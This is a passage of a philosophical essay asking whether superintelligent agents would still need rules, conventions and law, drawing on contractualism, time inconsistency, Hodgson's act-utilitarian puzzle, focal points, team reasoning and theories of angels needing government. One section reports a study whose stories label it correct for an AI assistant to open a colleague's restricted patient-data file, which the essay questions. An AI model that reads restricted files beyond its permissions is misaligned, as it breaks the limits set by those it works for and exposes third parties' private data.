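Heiner's condition takes the rule as given. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, explain where a rule might come from and when an agent should set it aside. Their contractualism holds that agents with different values should do what they would agree to under ideal bargaining conditions. Since nobody can hold an ideal negotiation before every decision, they propose that AI systems use approximations that take less time and computation. A system might consult the people affected, simulate their negotiation,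 ask what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way, or apply a rule, which they regard as the stored result of an earlier bargain.

They measure the value of an arrangement to the parties by the Nash product, which multiplies together what each party gains compared with not cooperating. The agent should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using that method. In symbols, it chooses the method *m* that maximises

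E[ ∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ) ]

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement that method *m* leads to, Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) is party *i*'s gain from it, ∏ multiplies these gains across all parties, *C* is the method's cost, and E is the average over what the agent doesn't know.

Suppose the pi and paperclip agents could negotiate a division of the asteroid that gives each a gain of 4, for a product of 16. A stored rule that divides asteroids by volume ignores where the metal is richest and gives gains of 3 and 4, for a product of 12. If we subtract 6 for the effort of negotiating and 1 for the effort of applying the rule, the rule scores 11 and negotiating scores 10. If faster thinking reduces the effort of negotiating to 3, negotiating scores 13 and is better than the rule. So an agent sets rules aside more often when thinking takes less effort, as in Heiner's condition, but thinking would need to take very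 little effort before rules lost all their use.

Storing a bargain also gives the agent a way to interpret the rule. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If everyone within earshot has agreed to a New Year's Eve party, the ban no longer matches what the neighbours would agree to, and an agent that knew this could allow an exception.

Levine and colleagues gave four language models 240 short stories in which an AI agent could break a rule, to see whether the models can trade effort against accuracy in this way. Breaking the rule did serious harm for a small benefit in the 120 easy cases, and little harm for a large benefit in the 120 hard cases. In one easy case, a research assistant could save its director about 15 minutes by opening a colleague's confidential file of patients' genetic data. In a hard case, the same assistant might need one figure from the colleague's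 restricted folder to win a $1 million grant, while the colleague was out of reach and a permissions error had left the file readable.

The researchers prompted each model in four ways: to answer only yes or no, to find and apply simple rules, to simulate a negotiation between the people affected, or to choose between rules and negotiation according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. They measured effort by counting the tokens, or pieces of words, that each model produced.

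| Prompt | Effort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | Very low | High on easy cases, noticeably lower on hard ones |
| Apply rules | Low | High on easy cases, low on hard ones |
| Simulate a negotiation | Highest | Nearly perfect on both |
| Choose a method | In between, and higher on hard cases | High on easy cases, and better than rules on hard ones |

Choosing a method helped the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the most.

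Accuracy here means agreement with labels that Levine and colleagues set themselves, treating the answer with the greatest mutual benefit as correct. In every hard case, the answer labelled correct was to break the rule. The negotiation prompt told the models to look for mutual benefit and ignore other moral ideas, so its near-perfect score shows mainly that the models could follow that instruction. Some labels are also open to dispute. For example, the $1 million would go to the director's group, and the story mentions no benefit to the colleague who owns the file.

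Levine and colleagues say that reaching agreement at scale is "costly and slow—even for advanced AI". If this is also true of superintelligent agents, they too would have reason to store bargains as rules. But the experiment measures how much text one model produces while imagining a negotiation, so it doesn't test how much time and effort several agents need to reach a real agreement. Superintelligence would surely make the computing easier. It might help much less with finding out what other parties want, which the paper also lists as a difficulty, especially if those parties gain by misleading the agent.

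### Law without general rules

Micro-directives, such as a speed limit for one driver on one wet bend, would give people something like the archangel's judgement. *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* quotes Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who forecast that a vast catalogue of such directives will free lawmakers from choosing between rules and standards. The legislature would only state its goal, and machines would predict which instruction best serves it in each case.

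One objection is that the machine can't calculate the driver's speed limit until somebody has decided what the limit should achieve. Driving more slowly saves lives but makes trips longer, so the best speed depends on how many hours of delay we should accept to prevent one death. Casey and Niblett agree that human lawmakers will still have to set the broad objectives. Drivers would then no longer see a general speed limit on the road, but the legislature would still make a general rule about what each driver's limit should achieve.

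The objection is stronger for agents with no common goal. No boundary on the asteroid would yield both the most digits and the most paperclips. A machine could issue perfect directives to the two agents only after they had agreed how much weight to give each goal.

### A planner that does better when bound

All these reasons for rules depend on the cost of judging cases, or on mistakes in judging them. Economists used to defend rules for governments partly on the same ground. Milton Friedman, for instance, wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate because policymakers have poor information and clumsy tools. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that a planner can do worse by choosing the best action each time than by following a rule, even if it knows what its policies will do and everyone agrees on what it should aim for.

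One of their examples is a flood plain. They gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose an estate would be worth 20 more to a developer on the plain than on dry ground. Floods would do 80 of damage to an unprotected estate, and a levee that prevents all the damage would cost taxpayers 50. The planner wants the highest total.

| Outcome | Developer | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
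| No estate on the plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estate with a levee | 20 | −50 | −30 |
| Estate without a levee | −60 | 0 | −60 |

The best outcome is no estate. But once the estate is there, the planner can choose only between −30 and −60, so it builds the levee. The developer foresees this, expects to gain 20, and builds. Suppose instead a binding rule forbids levees on the plain. The developer now expects to lose 60 if it builds there, so it stays on dry ground and the total is 0. The planner does better by 30 because the rule prevents it from building a levee, even though that would be its best choice once the estate existed.

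Announcing that there will be no levee doesn't help if the planner can still change its mind, since the developer knows the planner will want to build one once the houses are up. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best at the start is no longer best when it is time to carry it out.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even though the planner takes the whole future into account each time it acts. It arises because the developer decides earlier, based on what he expects the planner to do, and by the time the planner acts it is too late to influence him. Kydland and Prescott make the same point about patents. Once somebody has invented a drug, it is best to let everyone copy it, but if inventors expect that, fewer will do the research.

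Hare's archangel would do no better in the planner's place. Once the estate is finished, a levee is best for everyone affected, so he would build it. He might refuse if refusing would deter the next developer, because he counts all the consequences. But refusing does no good if there is no next developer, or if developers already understand exactly how he thinks. He would have been better off with a firm disposition against building levees, the kind of disposition Hare thought he could do without.

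The planner doesn't have to be kind either. Suppose the paperclip agent can build a furnace against the wall of the pi agent's data centre, and the pi agent would then rather pay for cooling than lose its processors. The paperclip agent can build the furnace and leave the pi agent to pay for the cooling, even though the pi agent cares only about digits of pi.

The problem arises only when agents have separate aims, though. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it arises even in a society of identical households. Such households have the same tastes, but each looks after its own interests. Copies of one agent that all wanted to maximize the same total would avoid the problem, because a copy in the developer's position would count the taxpayers' loss of 50 as its own and would not build.

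### Choosing a whole policy in advance

A superintelligent planner might try to avoid the problem by choosing between whole policies, rather than single actions, before the developer does anything. A policy is a complete list of what the planner would do in every situation. "Build no levee, even if there is an estate" leads to a total of 0, and "build a levee if there is an estate" leads to −30, so the planner picks the first and keeps to it whatever happens.

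This works because the planner has adopted a rule. It fixed the standard before the case arose and keeps to it even when the case alone favours something else. If the developer built anyway, the planner would have to let the estate flood, although a levee would improve the total by 30. Some people would find it odd to call that rational. The developer also has to expect this behaviour, so the policy is a norm.

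Such a rule need not look much like a human one. Kydland and Prescott allow policies that depend on what the planner observes, so a policy can contain exceptions. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) describes a version in which the government pays relief to flood victims instead of building levees, and a rule caps the payment at 10 per cent of the property's value. On the figures above, relief of a tenth of the damage would still leave the developer with a loss of 52. A superintelligent agent could write far more exceptions than any legislature and apply them all correctly. Its rules would not need to be as simple as human ones, but it would still have to fix its response beforehand.

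The planner may not need a court to hold it to its policy, either. Buol and Vaughan suggest a constitutional amendment as one way to bind a government, but also say that a reputation for keeping one's word can be enough. The policy can deter the developer without being perfectly credible. If he puts the probability that the planner will give in and build the levee at *q*, his expected payoff is 20*q* − 60(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above three quarters.

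A policy can deter only people who know about it. If the developer thought the planner decided case by case, he would build, the planner would refuse the levee, and the total would be −60, the worst outcome in the table. So the planner has to make its policy believable as well as choose it. Agents that can read code might do this by letting others inspect theirs.

The developer may also be able to choose a policy in advance. Suppose he resolves to build regardless of what the planner has decided, and the planner learns of this before settling its own policy. The planner's best policy is then to build the levee, and the developer gets his 20. If the planner settles its policy first and the developer learns of it, he stays on dry ground. If each fixes a policy without knowing the other's, the estate may be built without a levee.

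## Why perfect rationality does not settle coordination

The planner and the developer on the flood plain wanted different things, but agents who want the same thing may also need rules. D. H. Hodgson, an Australian lawyer and philosopher, argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that agents who shared a goal and reasoned perfectly would probably do worse than people who simply followed rules like "tell the truth" and "keep your promises".

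### Hodgson's circle

Hodgson was writing about act-utilitarians, who always do whatever will have the best consequences overall. He imagined a society in which everyone is a perfect act-utilitarian and knows that everyone else is too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* (2009) sets out his argument in eleven steps, which can be shortened to six:

1. Telling the truth and keeping promises are useful because people rely on them. A listener learns nothing from a statement she doesn't believe, and she can't plan around a promise she doesn't expect the speaker to keep.
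2. A perfect act-utilitarian tells the truth or keeps a promise only when doing so has the best consequences.
3. So he does these things reliably only if he thinks the listener expects him to.
4. The listener knows this, so she expects it only if she thinks he thinks she expects it.
5. Neither of them has a reason to form the expectation in the first place.
6. So they lose the benefits of information and promises, which all of them regard as a very bad result.

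The argument doesn't show that these agents would lie, because a speaker whom nobody has reason to believe has no more reason to lie than to tell the truth. Adrian Piper, in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, points out that the same circularity threatens any act whose value depends partly on someone expecting it.

Peter Singer tried to break the circle by observing that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. Suppose a stranger asks you which of ten buses goes to the hospital, and there is a 50 per cent chance she will believe your answer. If you name the right bus, she has a 1 in 2 chance of catching it. If you name a wrong one, she gets there only if she disbelieves you and then happens to pick the right bus from the other nine, which has a 1 in 18 chance. So you should tell the truth. She can work this out, so she should believe you.

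MIT OpenCourseWare's handout objects that this doesn't work for questions with two answers, such as whether there is a late train on Mondays. A true answer and a false one would each have an even chance of leading her to the right belief. Singer suggested rewording such questions to offer more options, but the handout replies that adding, say, claims about whether the moon is made of cheese would still leave only two answers that matter.

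The assumed 50 per cent is also a problem. With ten buses, telling the truth is better than lying only if the stranger's chance of taking the bus you name is above 1 in 10. If she gave your words no weight, her chance would be exactly 1 in 10. Singer's argument therefore works only if listeners already treat speech as at least slightly informative. A slight tendency is enough, because each agent's reasoning then strengthens the other's expectation.

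Singer proposed treating a promise as a kind of prediction. The speaker says he expects to do something because it now seems best, and will do it unless the balance of consequences changes. This is less useful than an ordinary promise. You can turn down other invitations if a friend promises to meet you at noon, but you might not want to if he only predicts that he will come unless something better turns up. Singer also argued that the agents would keep promises to support a useful practice. Hodgson had already answered that if they made a habit of keeping promises even when breaking them would be better, they would have partly given up act-utilitarianism.

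### Lewis's reply

David Lewis answered Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). In Lewis's example, two act-utilitarians are in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one, and things go well only if both push the same colour. One sends the other a message that he has pushed red. On Hodgson's reasoning, the message gives the other no reason to push red.

Lewis objected that Hodgson tacitly assumed the agents know only what the example states. They might also know that people in their community tell the truth in such situations, which is consistent with everyone being a perfect act-utilitarian. If the receiver knows that people tell the truth, he has a good reason to push red, so the sender has a good reason to be truthful.

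Even on this reply, the extra knowledge doesn't follow from the agents' rationality or goodwill. They would do equally well in a community where everyone said "red" after pushing green, as long as everyone knew it. So the agents need a convention of truthfulness, and they can rely on one. Regan (1980) similarly concludes in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* that if everyone successfully follows act-utilitarianism, this neither guarantees nor rules out truth-telling and promising.

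Piper thinks Lewis begs the question. In her view, agents whose only public principle was to do what is best could never have established the practice that Lewis lets them rely on. But a practice can start by luck. Two agents with no reason to prefer either button still have to push one, and if they choose at random they will match half the time. It is less clear whether a lucky match gives them any reason to push the same button again. Superintelligent agents built by humans might not need luck, since they could begin with human languages and a long record of how people have used them.

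### High and Low

Hodgson also made his point with a simple game, which the economist Michael Bacharach later named Hi-Lo. Suppose one of the pi and paperclip agents' two radio channels, High, is clearer than the other, Low, so both agents would be better off using High.

| | B uses High | B uses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the chance that B uses High is *p*, A can expect 2*p* from High and 1 − *p* from Low, so High is better only if *p* is above one third. A therefore has to know what B will do, and B has the same problem with A. Both using High is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both using Low. In a third equilibrium, each uses High with probability one third and both average only 2/3.

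Regan uses a similar example in which two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, since pushing alone would have lowered the total from 6 to 0. Both have followed act-utilitarianism faultlessly, yet the result is worth 4 less than if both had pushed.

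Almost everyone who plays Hi-Lo picks High, and it would be very surprising if superintelligent agents didn't. It is harder to say what justifies the choice. The fact that the agents do best if both pick High doesn't by itself justify picking it, because each agent controls only its own choice.

One suggestion is that an agent with no idea what the other will do should treat the other's two options as equally likely. High is then worth 1 and Low 1/2, so both choose High. This gives the right answer here, but the reasoning is odd, since A knows that B reasons about the choice rather than picking at random. It also gives the wrong answer in slightly harder games. Suppose there are four channels, three worth 10 each that the agents cannot tell apart, and a fourth worth 9. If A thinks B is equally likely to use any of the four, each of the better channels has an expected value of 2.5 and the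 fourth 2.25. So both agents pick one of the three at random, match a third of the time and average about 3.3. They would have got 9 each if they had both used the fourth.

### Focal points

When people have to coordinate without talking, they often choose whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Robert Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* discusses an example from the philosopher David Gauthier. In 1910, a traveller from Leicester has arranged for a friend to meet her train in London at five past twelve. They realise too late to contact each other that two trains arrive then, a Midland train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Neither cares which station they use. But both know that the Midland line carries more passengers, so they may both settle on St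 Pancras.

Standard game theory uses only the payoffs, which are the same for both stations. With only these to go on, the players can do no better than each pick a station at random, which gives them a one in two chance of meeting. Schelling thought this was a reason to change the theory, since a theory of how to play well should do at least as well as people do without it. In his informal survey, people were good at finding focal points, and controlled experiments later confirmed this.

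Gauthier tried to get the same result without changing the theory. He had the two friends redescribe their options as "go for the station that stands out" and "ignore what stands out and pick at random". If meeting is worth 5 to each friend, each gets 5 if both choose the first option and an average of 2.5 otherwise. They now have one equilibrium that is better for both than any other, much as in Hi-Lo. Gauthier added a principle that agents should do their part in such an equilibrium. But as Sugden argues, standard theory can't justify that principle in Hi-Lo, so redescribing the options replaces one puzzle with another.

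Whether an option stands out also depends on how the players see the options. Bacharach imagined two players who each mark one of ten shapes, nine triangles and a circle, and win only if they mark the same one. If the triangles look alike to them, they are certain to match if both mark the circle, but have only a one in nine chance if each picks a triangle at random.

Two agents of identical design would probably notice the same things, so focal points should work well for them. They might not even need a focal point, because two copies of a program that receive the same inputs and use no randomness will make the same choice. This is less helpful when they need to do different things. If one copy should search the north side of an asteroid and the other the south, copies that think alike will go to the same side. They could each choose a side at random until they differ, which takes two tries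 on average and fails ten times in a row less than once in a thousand. Or they could follow a convention, such as sending the copy with the lower serial number north.

Focal points are much less dependable for agents of alien design. The pi agent would presumably notice the circle, but the paperclip agent might be more interested in the outline that would take the most wire. Sharper perception could make matters worse, because an agent that registered the exact angles of every triangle would see ten unique shapes where a human sees one. Each agent could try to work out what would stand out to the other, but if both did, they might swap choices and still fail to coordinate.

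### Precedent

The agents could also do whatever worked last time. Lewis gave precedent a large part in his account of convention. If the pi and paperclip agents both used channel 1 for the last debris warning, each can expect the other to use it again.

In *Rationality, coordination, and convention*, Margaret Gilbert (1990) denied that precedent helps agents who have only their rationality to go on. What the agents did last time doesn't change the payoffs. Agent A should repeat its choice only if agent B will, and B only if A will, and neither can assume that the other acts from habit. Humans tend to repeat themselves and expect others to, but Gilbert argued that this is a fact about humans that doesn't follow from rationality alone. She had raised a similar doubt about focal points in *Rationality and Salience*, where she asked whether the mere fact that an option stands out gives perfect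 reasoners any reason to choose it. She suggested that rational expectations may require commitments like those people make in agreements.

Gilbert's objection works only if a precedent makes no difference at all to what the agents expect. If two channels are equally good, A should use channel 1 as soon as it thinks the chance that B will use it is more than 50 per cent. A precedent that raised the chance from 50 to 51 per cent would be enough, and if B knew this about A, B would have even more reason to use channel 1. Precedent might make no difference to the ideal reasoners in a proof, but a superintelligent agent that learned from experience could hardly watch another agent use channel 1 a hundred times and learn nothing about what it will do next.

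Regan makes a similar point about another of Hodgson's examples, an act-utilitarian ruler called Rex who punishes crimes only to deter later ones. Suppose everyone knows that only *n* more crimes are possible. Punishing the last one would deter nobody, so Rex won't do it. Everyone knows this, so punishing the one before would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier crime. Regan replies that this argument assumes nothing Rex does can change what people expect of him. If that were true, Rex would be right not to punish anyone. But if people can learn from what Rex does, punishing somebody may deter others, and an act-utilitarian could have a reason to do it. Regan doesn't prove that people would learn from it, but he sees no reason why act-utilitarians should be less able than anyone else to influence expectations by their behaviour.

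In *Coordination and Hyperrationality*, Paul Weirich (2018) agrees with Gilbert that agents who are rational only in the game theorist's sense may fail to coordinate. But he thinks fully rational agents can use what rationality permits as well as what it requires, and may then coordinate without jointly accepting any principle. For instance, rationality permits an agent to stay on channel 1 even though nothing requires it to.

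Copies of one agent could easily use precedent, since each could predict the other's habits from its own. Agents of different designs might disagree about what counts as doing the same thing again. Suppose the pi and paperclip agents divided their last asteroid at its equator, and the next one is shaped like a dumbbell and tumbles without a fixed axis. One agent might cut it at the narrow part and the other into equal masses. They would need several more cases before either could be confident how the other would extend the pattern.

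### Team reasoning

Sugden illustrates the remaining proposal with two footballers. One can pass left or right, and the other has to run left or right at the same moment. If both go left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring, and if both go right, an 11 per cent chance. If they go different ways, they have no chance. The day before the match, the coach tells them both to go right. The first player asks why he should, since going right is good only if his teammate does the same. The coach points out that the teammate is in the room too. The player answers that the coach hasn't given the teammate a reason to go right either.

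The coach tells the players what they should do together, while the player wants to know what he should do given what he expects someone else to do. Bacharach and Sugden developed theories in which people can reason as the coach does. A team reasoner works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does its own part. Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency*, set this out as an explicit inference from premises about the situation and the group's aim to a conclusion about what to do. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is High and High, so each player chooses High. In the game with four channels, a team reasoner sees that aiming for 10 would yield only 3.3 on average, and picks the channel worth 9.

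Team reasoning raises the question of why an agent should think as part of a team. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, show that an agent that identifies with a group can rationally choose the outcome that is best for everyone. But a paperclip agent need not identify with anybody. The version of team reasoning that Sugden finds in Gauthier's later work suits it better, because each agent keeps its own goal and does its part in whatever the parties would have agreed to if they could have made a binding contract. The pi and paperclip agents would both have agreed to High.

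An agent also needs some reason to think that the other agent reasons in the same way. If A thinks that B uses High when it reasons as part of a team and Low when it doesn't, A should use High only if the chance that B reasons as part of a team is above one third. Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, takes this into account by having each agent first identify who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do its part in the best plan for that group. Copies of a team reasoner can be fairly sure that they all reason this way, but an alien agent might have been designed without any way of asking what "we" should do.

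### When no option is best for everyone

Team reasoning settles Hi-Lo because one outcome is better for both agents than any other. If two channels are equally good, there are two best combinations, so team reasoners need a focal point or a precedent to choose between them. Sometimes the agents rank the options differently, for example when channel 1 is easier for A to receive and channel 2 is easier for B.

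| | B uses channel 1 | B uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses channel 1** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses channel 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If each agent uses its favourite, both get nothing. If they randomise so that neither can gain by changing strategy, each uses its favourite three fifths of the time. However intelligent they are, they then match 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, which is less than either would get by giving in to the other.

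Adding up the payoffs doesn't help either, since both matching outcomes total 5, and a total means little when one number stands for digits and the other for paperclips. Tossing a coin would be fair and give each agent an average of 2.5, but both have to see the same coin. They might use the number of sunspots, choosing channel 1 if it is even and channel 2 if it is odd. But they could equally use the opposite rule or another star, so they need a convention about which random source and rule to use. Both agents must also be willing to follow that convention when the result favors the other.

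### What talking can and cannot replace

The most obvious solution is for the agents to talk. In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert says that if the parties could agree on who does what, the situation would not be very problematic. Drivers need a standing rule about which side of the road to use because they can't negotiate at every bend. Agents that exchanged thousands of messages a second could settle each encounter separately and so do without many of the conventions that humans need.

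Superintelligent agents would still need some rules even if they could talk, because Hodgson's circle applies to messages too. Suppose A announces "High" before a game of Hi-Lo, but B always plays Low whatever it hears. A's best reply is to play Low as well, and it might then send any message. B loses nothing by ignoring messages that carry no information about what A will do. Ignoring all talk is therefore an equilibrium, even though both agents would be better off listening.

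A can resolve this by saying "High", provided that both agents understand the word in the same way and B gives it enough weight to raise its estimate that A will use High above one third. B will then use High, and A will want to do what it said. A also has no motive to mislead B, because if A planned to use Low, it would want B to use Low too. They therefore need no sanction. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent that plans to take the whole asteroid benefits from announcing that it will keep to its own half, so a shared language isn't enough.

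Lewis considers a shared language a convention, since another language would have worked as well. In a passage quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014), he accepts that truthfulness in a language is also a social contract among decent people, and sees no reason it can't be both. Piper adds in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that if telling the truth depends on shared habits of speech, it is unclear whether ideal act-utilitarians could communicate at all before they had such habits.

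Copies of one agent would share a message format from the start. The format would still be a convention, but nobody would have had to establish it.

Agents of alien design would have to build a language, and even a very simple one takes some coordination. In Lewis's signalling game, with two states of the world and two signals, the agents can learn from a single trial whether they attach the same meanings to the signals. If they don't, exactly one of them has to switch, because if both do, they will still misunderstand each other. They can each decide at random whether to switch, and with a fast connection they would probably have matching meanings within a fraction of a second. They could then use the signals to agree on other things, including who should switch next time. Agents that first met when something was about to hit them both wouldn't have time for this and would have to rely on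 conventions they already shared.

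## Whether morally perfect agents would need law

Hodgson's act-utilitarians were perfectly good and perfectly rational, and they still needed conventions. But a convention can work without officials. Political philosophers have long asked whether people who never did wrong would also need a government to administer and enforce laws.

### Madison's angels and Kant's devils

James Madison wrote in *The Federalist*, number 51 (1788), that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary." On this view, people need government because they aren't good enough to restrain themselves. In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), the philosopher Gregory Kavka found the same idea among Marxists, who expect the state to wither away after a communist revolution, and libertarians, who think the state's only legitimate job is to stop people violating one another's rights.

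Immanuel Kant wrote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a nation of devils could set up a state, if they had understanding. Each devil wants laws because it wants to survive, but would secretly like to exempt itself from them. A well-designed constitution sets the devils' selfish intentions against one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no such intentions.

Madison's angels have good will, but he does not say how much they know. Kant's devils have understanding but no good will. The pi and paperclip agents are closer to Kant's devils, although they are indifferent to others rather than wicked. Unlike Hart's devils, they care about what they would lose in a fight.

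Kant would not have accepted Madison's claim about angels either. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that however good and law-abiding people are, they can't be secure from one another's violence without public law, because without it each person has a right to do what seems right to him without deferring to anyone else's opinion.

### Kavka's quarrelling angels

Kavka also thought that angels would need government. He defined a government, roughly, as a body that claims the right to enforce its decisions in a territory and has the power to do so. The mafia doesn't usually qualify, because the public authorities are stronger and it rarely claims to be legitimate, but a gang would if it claimed legitimate authority over a district the police could not enter.

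He held that his angels would not all think or behave alike, because moral questions are so complex and reasonable moral outlooks so varied. The table lists the kinds of dispute in his argument, with invented examples in which two angels find an asteroid. The last column covers the case where both angels know every fact except, perhaps, the truth about morality.

| Source of dispute | Example | If both knew all the facts |
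|---|---|---|
| Evidence that is incomplete or hard to weigh | They disagree about whether mining would send debris towards a colony | Disappears |
| Motivated beliefs | One wants to mine, and so looks harder for evidence that the colony is safe | Disappears |
| Applying a principle to a case | Both oppose reckless mining, but disagree about whether a one-in-a-million risk is reckless | Shrinks |
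| The scope of a principle or the meaning of a moral term | They disagree about whether the duty not to harm anyone covers inactive backups | May remain |
| Different rankings of values | One wants to build shelters with the metal now, and the other wants to save it for later generations | Remains |
| Legitimate interests that conflict | Each needs the metal to repair its own home | Remains |

Whether the disputes about principles and values would remain depends partly on metaethics. If there are objective moral truths and both angels know them, they should agree about what matters most. They could still have conflicting interests, and several ways of dividing the metal might be equally good morally.

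Kavka used a model adapted from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* to answer the obvious objection that angels would compromise. In this model, compromisers care most about avoiding a quarrel, uncompromisers never give way, and avengers compromise with everyone except those who have refused to compromise with them. Uncompromisers get their way against compromisers, so if new members of the society copy whoever is successful, more and more of them will refuse to compromise. Kavka thought angels could refuse without acting immorally.

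An example with invented numbers illustrates how this might end. Suppose that every pair of angels has ten disputes, each with the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma over the asteroid: 3 each if both compromise, 1 each if neither does, and 5 for an angel that holds out alone while the other gets 0. Once the compromisers have gone, an avenger gets 30 from its ten disputes with another avenger and 9 from its ten with an uncompromiser. An uncompromiser gets 14 from its disputes with an avenger and 10 from those with another uncompromiser. So avengers do better than uncompromisers if they make up more than 1/17 of the population, and worse if they make up less.

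With these numbers, a society of avengers would be peaceful, so the model shows only that voluntary compromise can break down. Kavka noted that a population might alternate between the two states over the very long run. He also assumed that angels have the same number of disputes, with the same opponents, whatever their strategy. If they could avoid stubborn neighbours, stubbornness would be less advantageous.

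Angels might instead promise to accept the decisions of an arbitrator. Kavka replied that an angel who values something above agreement or keeping promises will either refuse to promise or break the promise when enough is at stake. If someone forces the angels to obey the arbitrator, that arrangement is a government.

### The ideal anarchists

Ideal anarchists are philosophers who think that a perfectly just society would need no state. The Mises Institute's *Unequivocal Justice*, a very favourable review of Christopher Freiman's 2017 book of the same name, sets out his main argument. Suppose that a town needs a levee to protect it from a flood, but each resident would rather let the others pay for it. The usual solution is for the state to make everyone pay. Freiman replies that if people are perfectly just, and justice requires a levee, they will pay for it without being forced. If people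 are selfish, he argues, the officials will be selfish too, and we can't assume that the state will act justly.

This is a good objection to anyone who compares selfish residents with saintly officials. It doesn't answer Kavka's argument, because morally perfect people might all be willing to pay for a levee but still disagree about whether to build one or move the town uphill.

*Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog, argues that Kavka's argument works only if it is morally permissible for angels to fight over their disagreements when they could agree on a peaceful way to settle them. It must also be permissible for others to stop the fight, and setting up a state must be the best way to do so. The post grants that this could happen in bizarre circumstances, for example if a supervillain made 95 per cent of people believe that everyone else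 was a mass murderer. Normally, though, angels would recognise one another as angels and settle their differences without force.

The view that morally perfect agents would not need penalties assumes that they can recognize one another. John Rawls thought that even people who share a sense of justice may not fully trust one another, and that some may stop doing their part because they suspect others of not doing theirs. In his view, penalties could remove this suspicion even if the state hardly ever had to impose them. Superintelligent agents might have the same problem, since they may not know one another's goals. If they could inspect those goals, they would not need penalties for this purpose.

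In *Why not anarchism?*, Brennan and Freiman (2022) describe a camping trip modelled on one in G. A. Cohen's *Why Not Socialism?* Cohen's campers share equipment and divide up chores without buying or selling anything, and he thought most people would prefer this to a trip run like a market. Brennan and Freiman use their version to argue that cooperation without a state is more desirable in itself than cooperation under one. They also argue that large societies would not need a state if everyone in them were morally perfect.

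*Is Market Society Intrinsically Repugnant?* casts doubt on this kind of argument. It describes an anarchist camping trip that becomes increasingly repugnant as the campers turn to democracy, and concludes that such stories provide no interesting objection to democracy or to markets. The size of the group also matters, as it did with Hume's meadow. A million campers couldn't decide over breakfast who would fish where, so they would need a rule and a way to find out what it was. An ideal anarchist could accept both, as long as nobody forced the campers to follow the rule.

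### Estlund on justice when nobody does wrong

Estlund (2017), in *Prime Justice*, asks what a society's basic institutions ought to be like if everyone always did what was right. He calls the standard for institutions in such a world prime justice. In his example, two people both want most of the water in a stream. Neither has done anything wrong by wanting it, so the question of how to share the water justly arises even if both are morally flawless.

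Estlund contrasts it with concessive standards, which apply only because somebody does wrong. Professor Procrastinate, for example, ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But he won't write it even if he accepts, so perhaps he ought to decline. He would have no duty to decline if he did accept and write the review. His duty to accept and write it exists whether or not he fulfils it, so Estlund concludes that this duty is more fundamental. Prisons seem to be like the duty to decline, since most of the reasons for having them depend on somebody committing crimes.

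Estlund doesn't say what prime justice would require, but he thinks more than one combination of a property system and moral norms might satisfy it. If so, flawless agents would have to settle on one combination, or some of them might fence off land that others expected to share. He suggests that bans on cruelty and domination might belong to all of these arrangements.

In his earlier book *Democratic Authority*, Estlund argued for the authority of the state by describing Prejuria, a society without a criminal justice system. At least a dozen people say they saw a shopkeeper called Ms Powers sneaking out of a rival's shop just before it burned down. Her neighbours stop talking to or trading with her, and some of them attack her. Bleeding Heart Libertarians objects that people who behave like this are not morally perfect, so Prejuria can't show that morally perfect people would need a state.

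If the neighbours were morally perfect, they would not attack Ms Powers, but they would still have to find out what had happened. She might have gone in to put out a fire that somebody else had started by accident. Her rival and her friends might weigh the evidence differently, and somebody would have to decide who should pay for the damage. They would probably not need a prison, but they would need something like a trial.

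### Raz's society of angels

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the example of angels to argue that law could exist without force. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagined beings who had more than enough reason to obey the law without sanctions, and knew it. They might still need a legislature to coordinate their actions and courts to settle disputes. Miotto, Almeida and Struchiner (2023) recount in *Law, Coercion and Folk Intuitions* that Raz thought such a legal system was "humanly impossible, but logically possible". Hart had made a similar suggestion in 1955 about people who only needed to be told what to do, and who would have courts to help them where the rules were unclear.

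Raz's theory of authority explains how a court could settle disputes without threats. He thought that an authority's decision gives people an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If two angels ask a court which of them may mine an asteroid, the ruling gives each a reason to obey and a reason to set aside its own view of who has the better claim. The ruling wouldn't settle the dispute if they went back to arguing about their claims.

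Raz later argued that an authority is normally legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Superintelligent agents would rarely gain from an authority on questions that each of them could answer alone. But an authority that assigned them orbits could easily help, because the best orbit for each agent depends on which orbits the others use.

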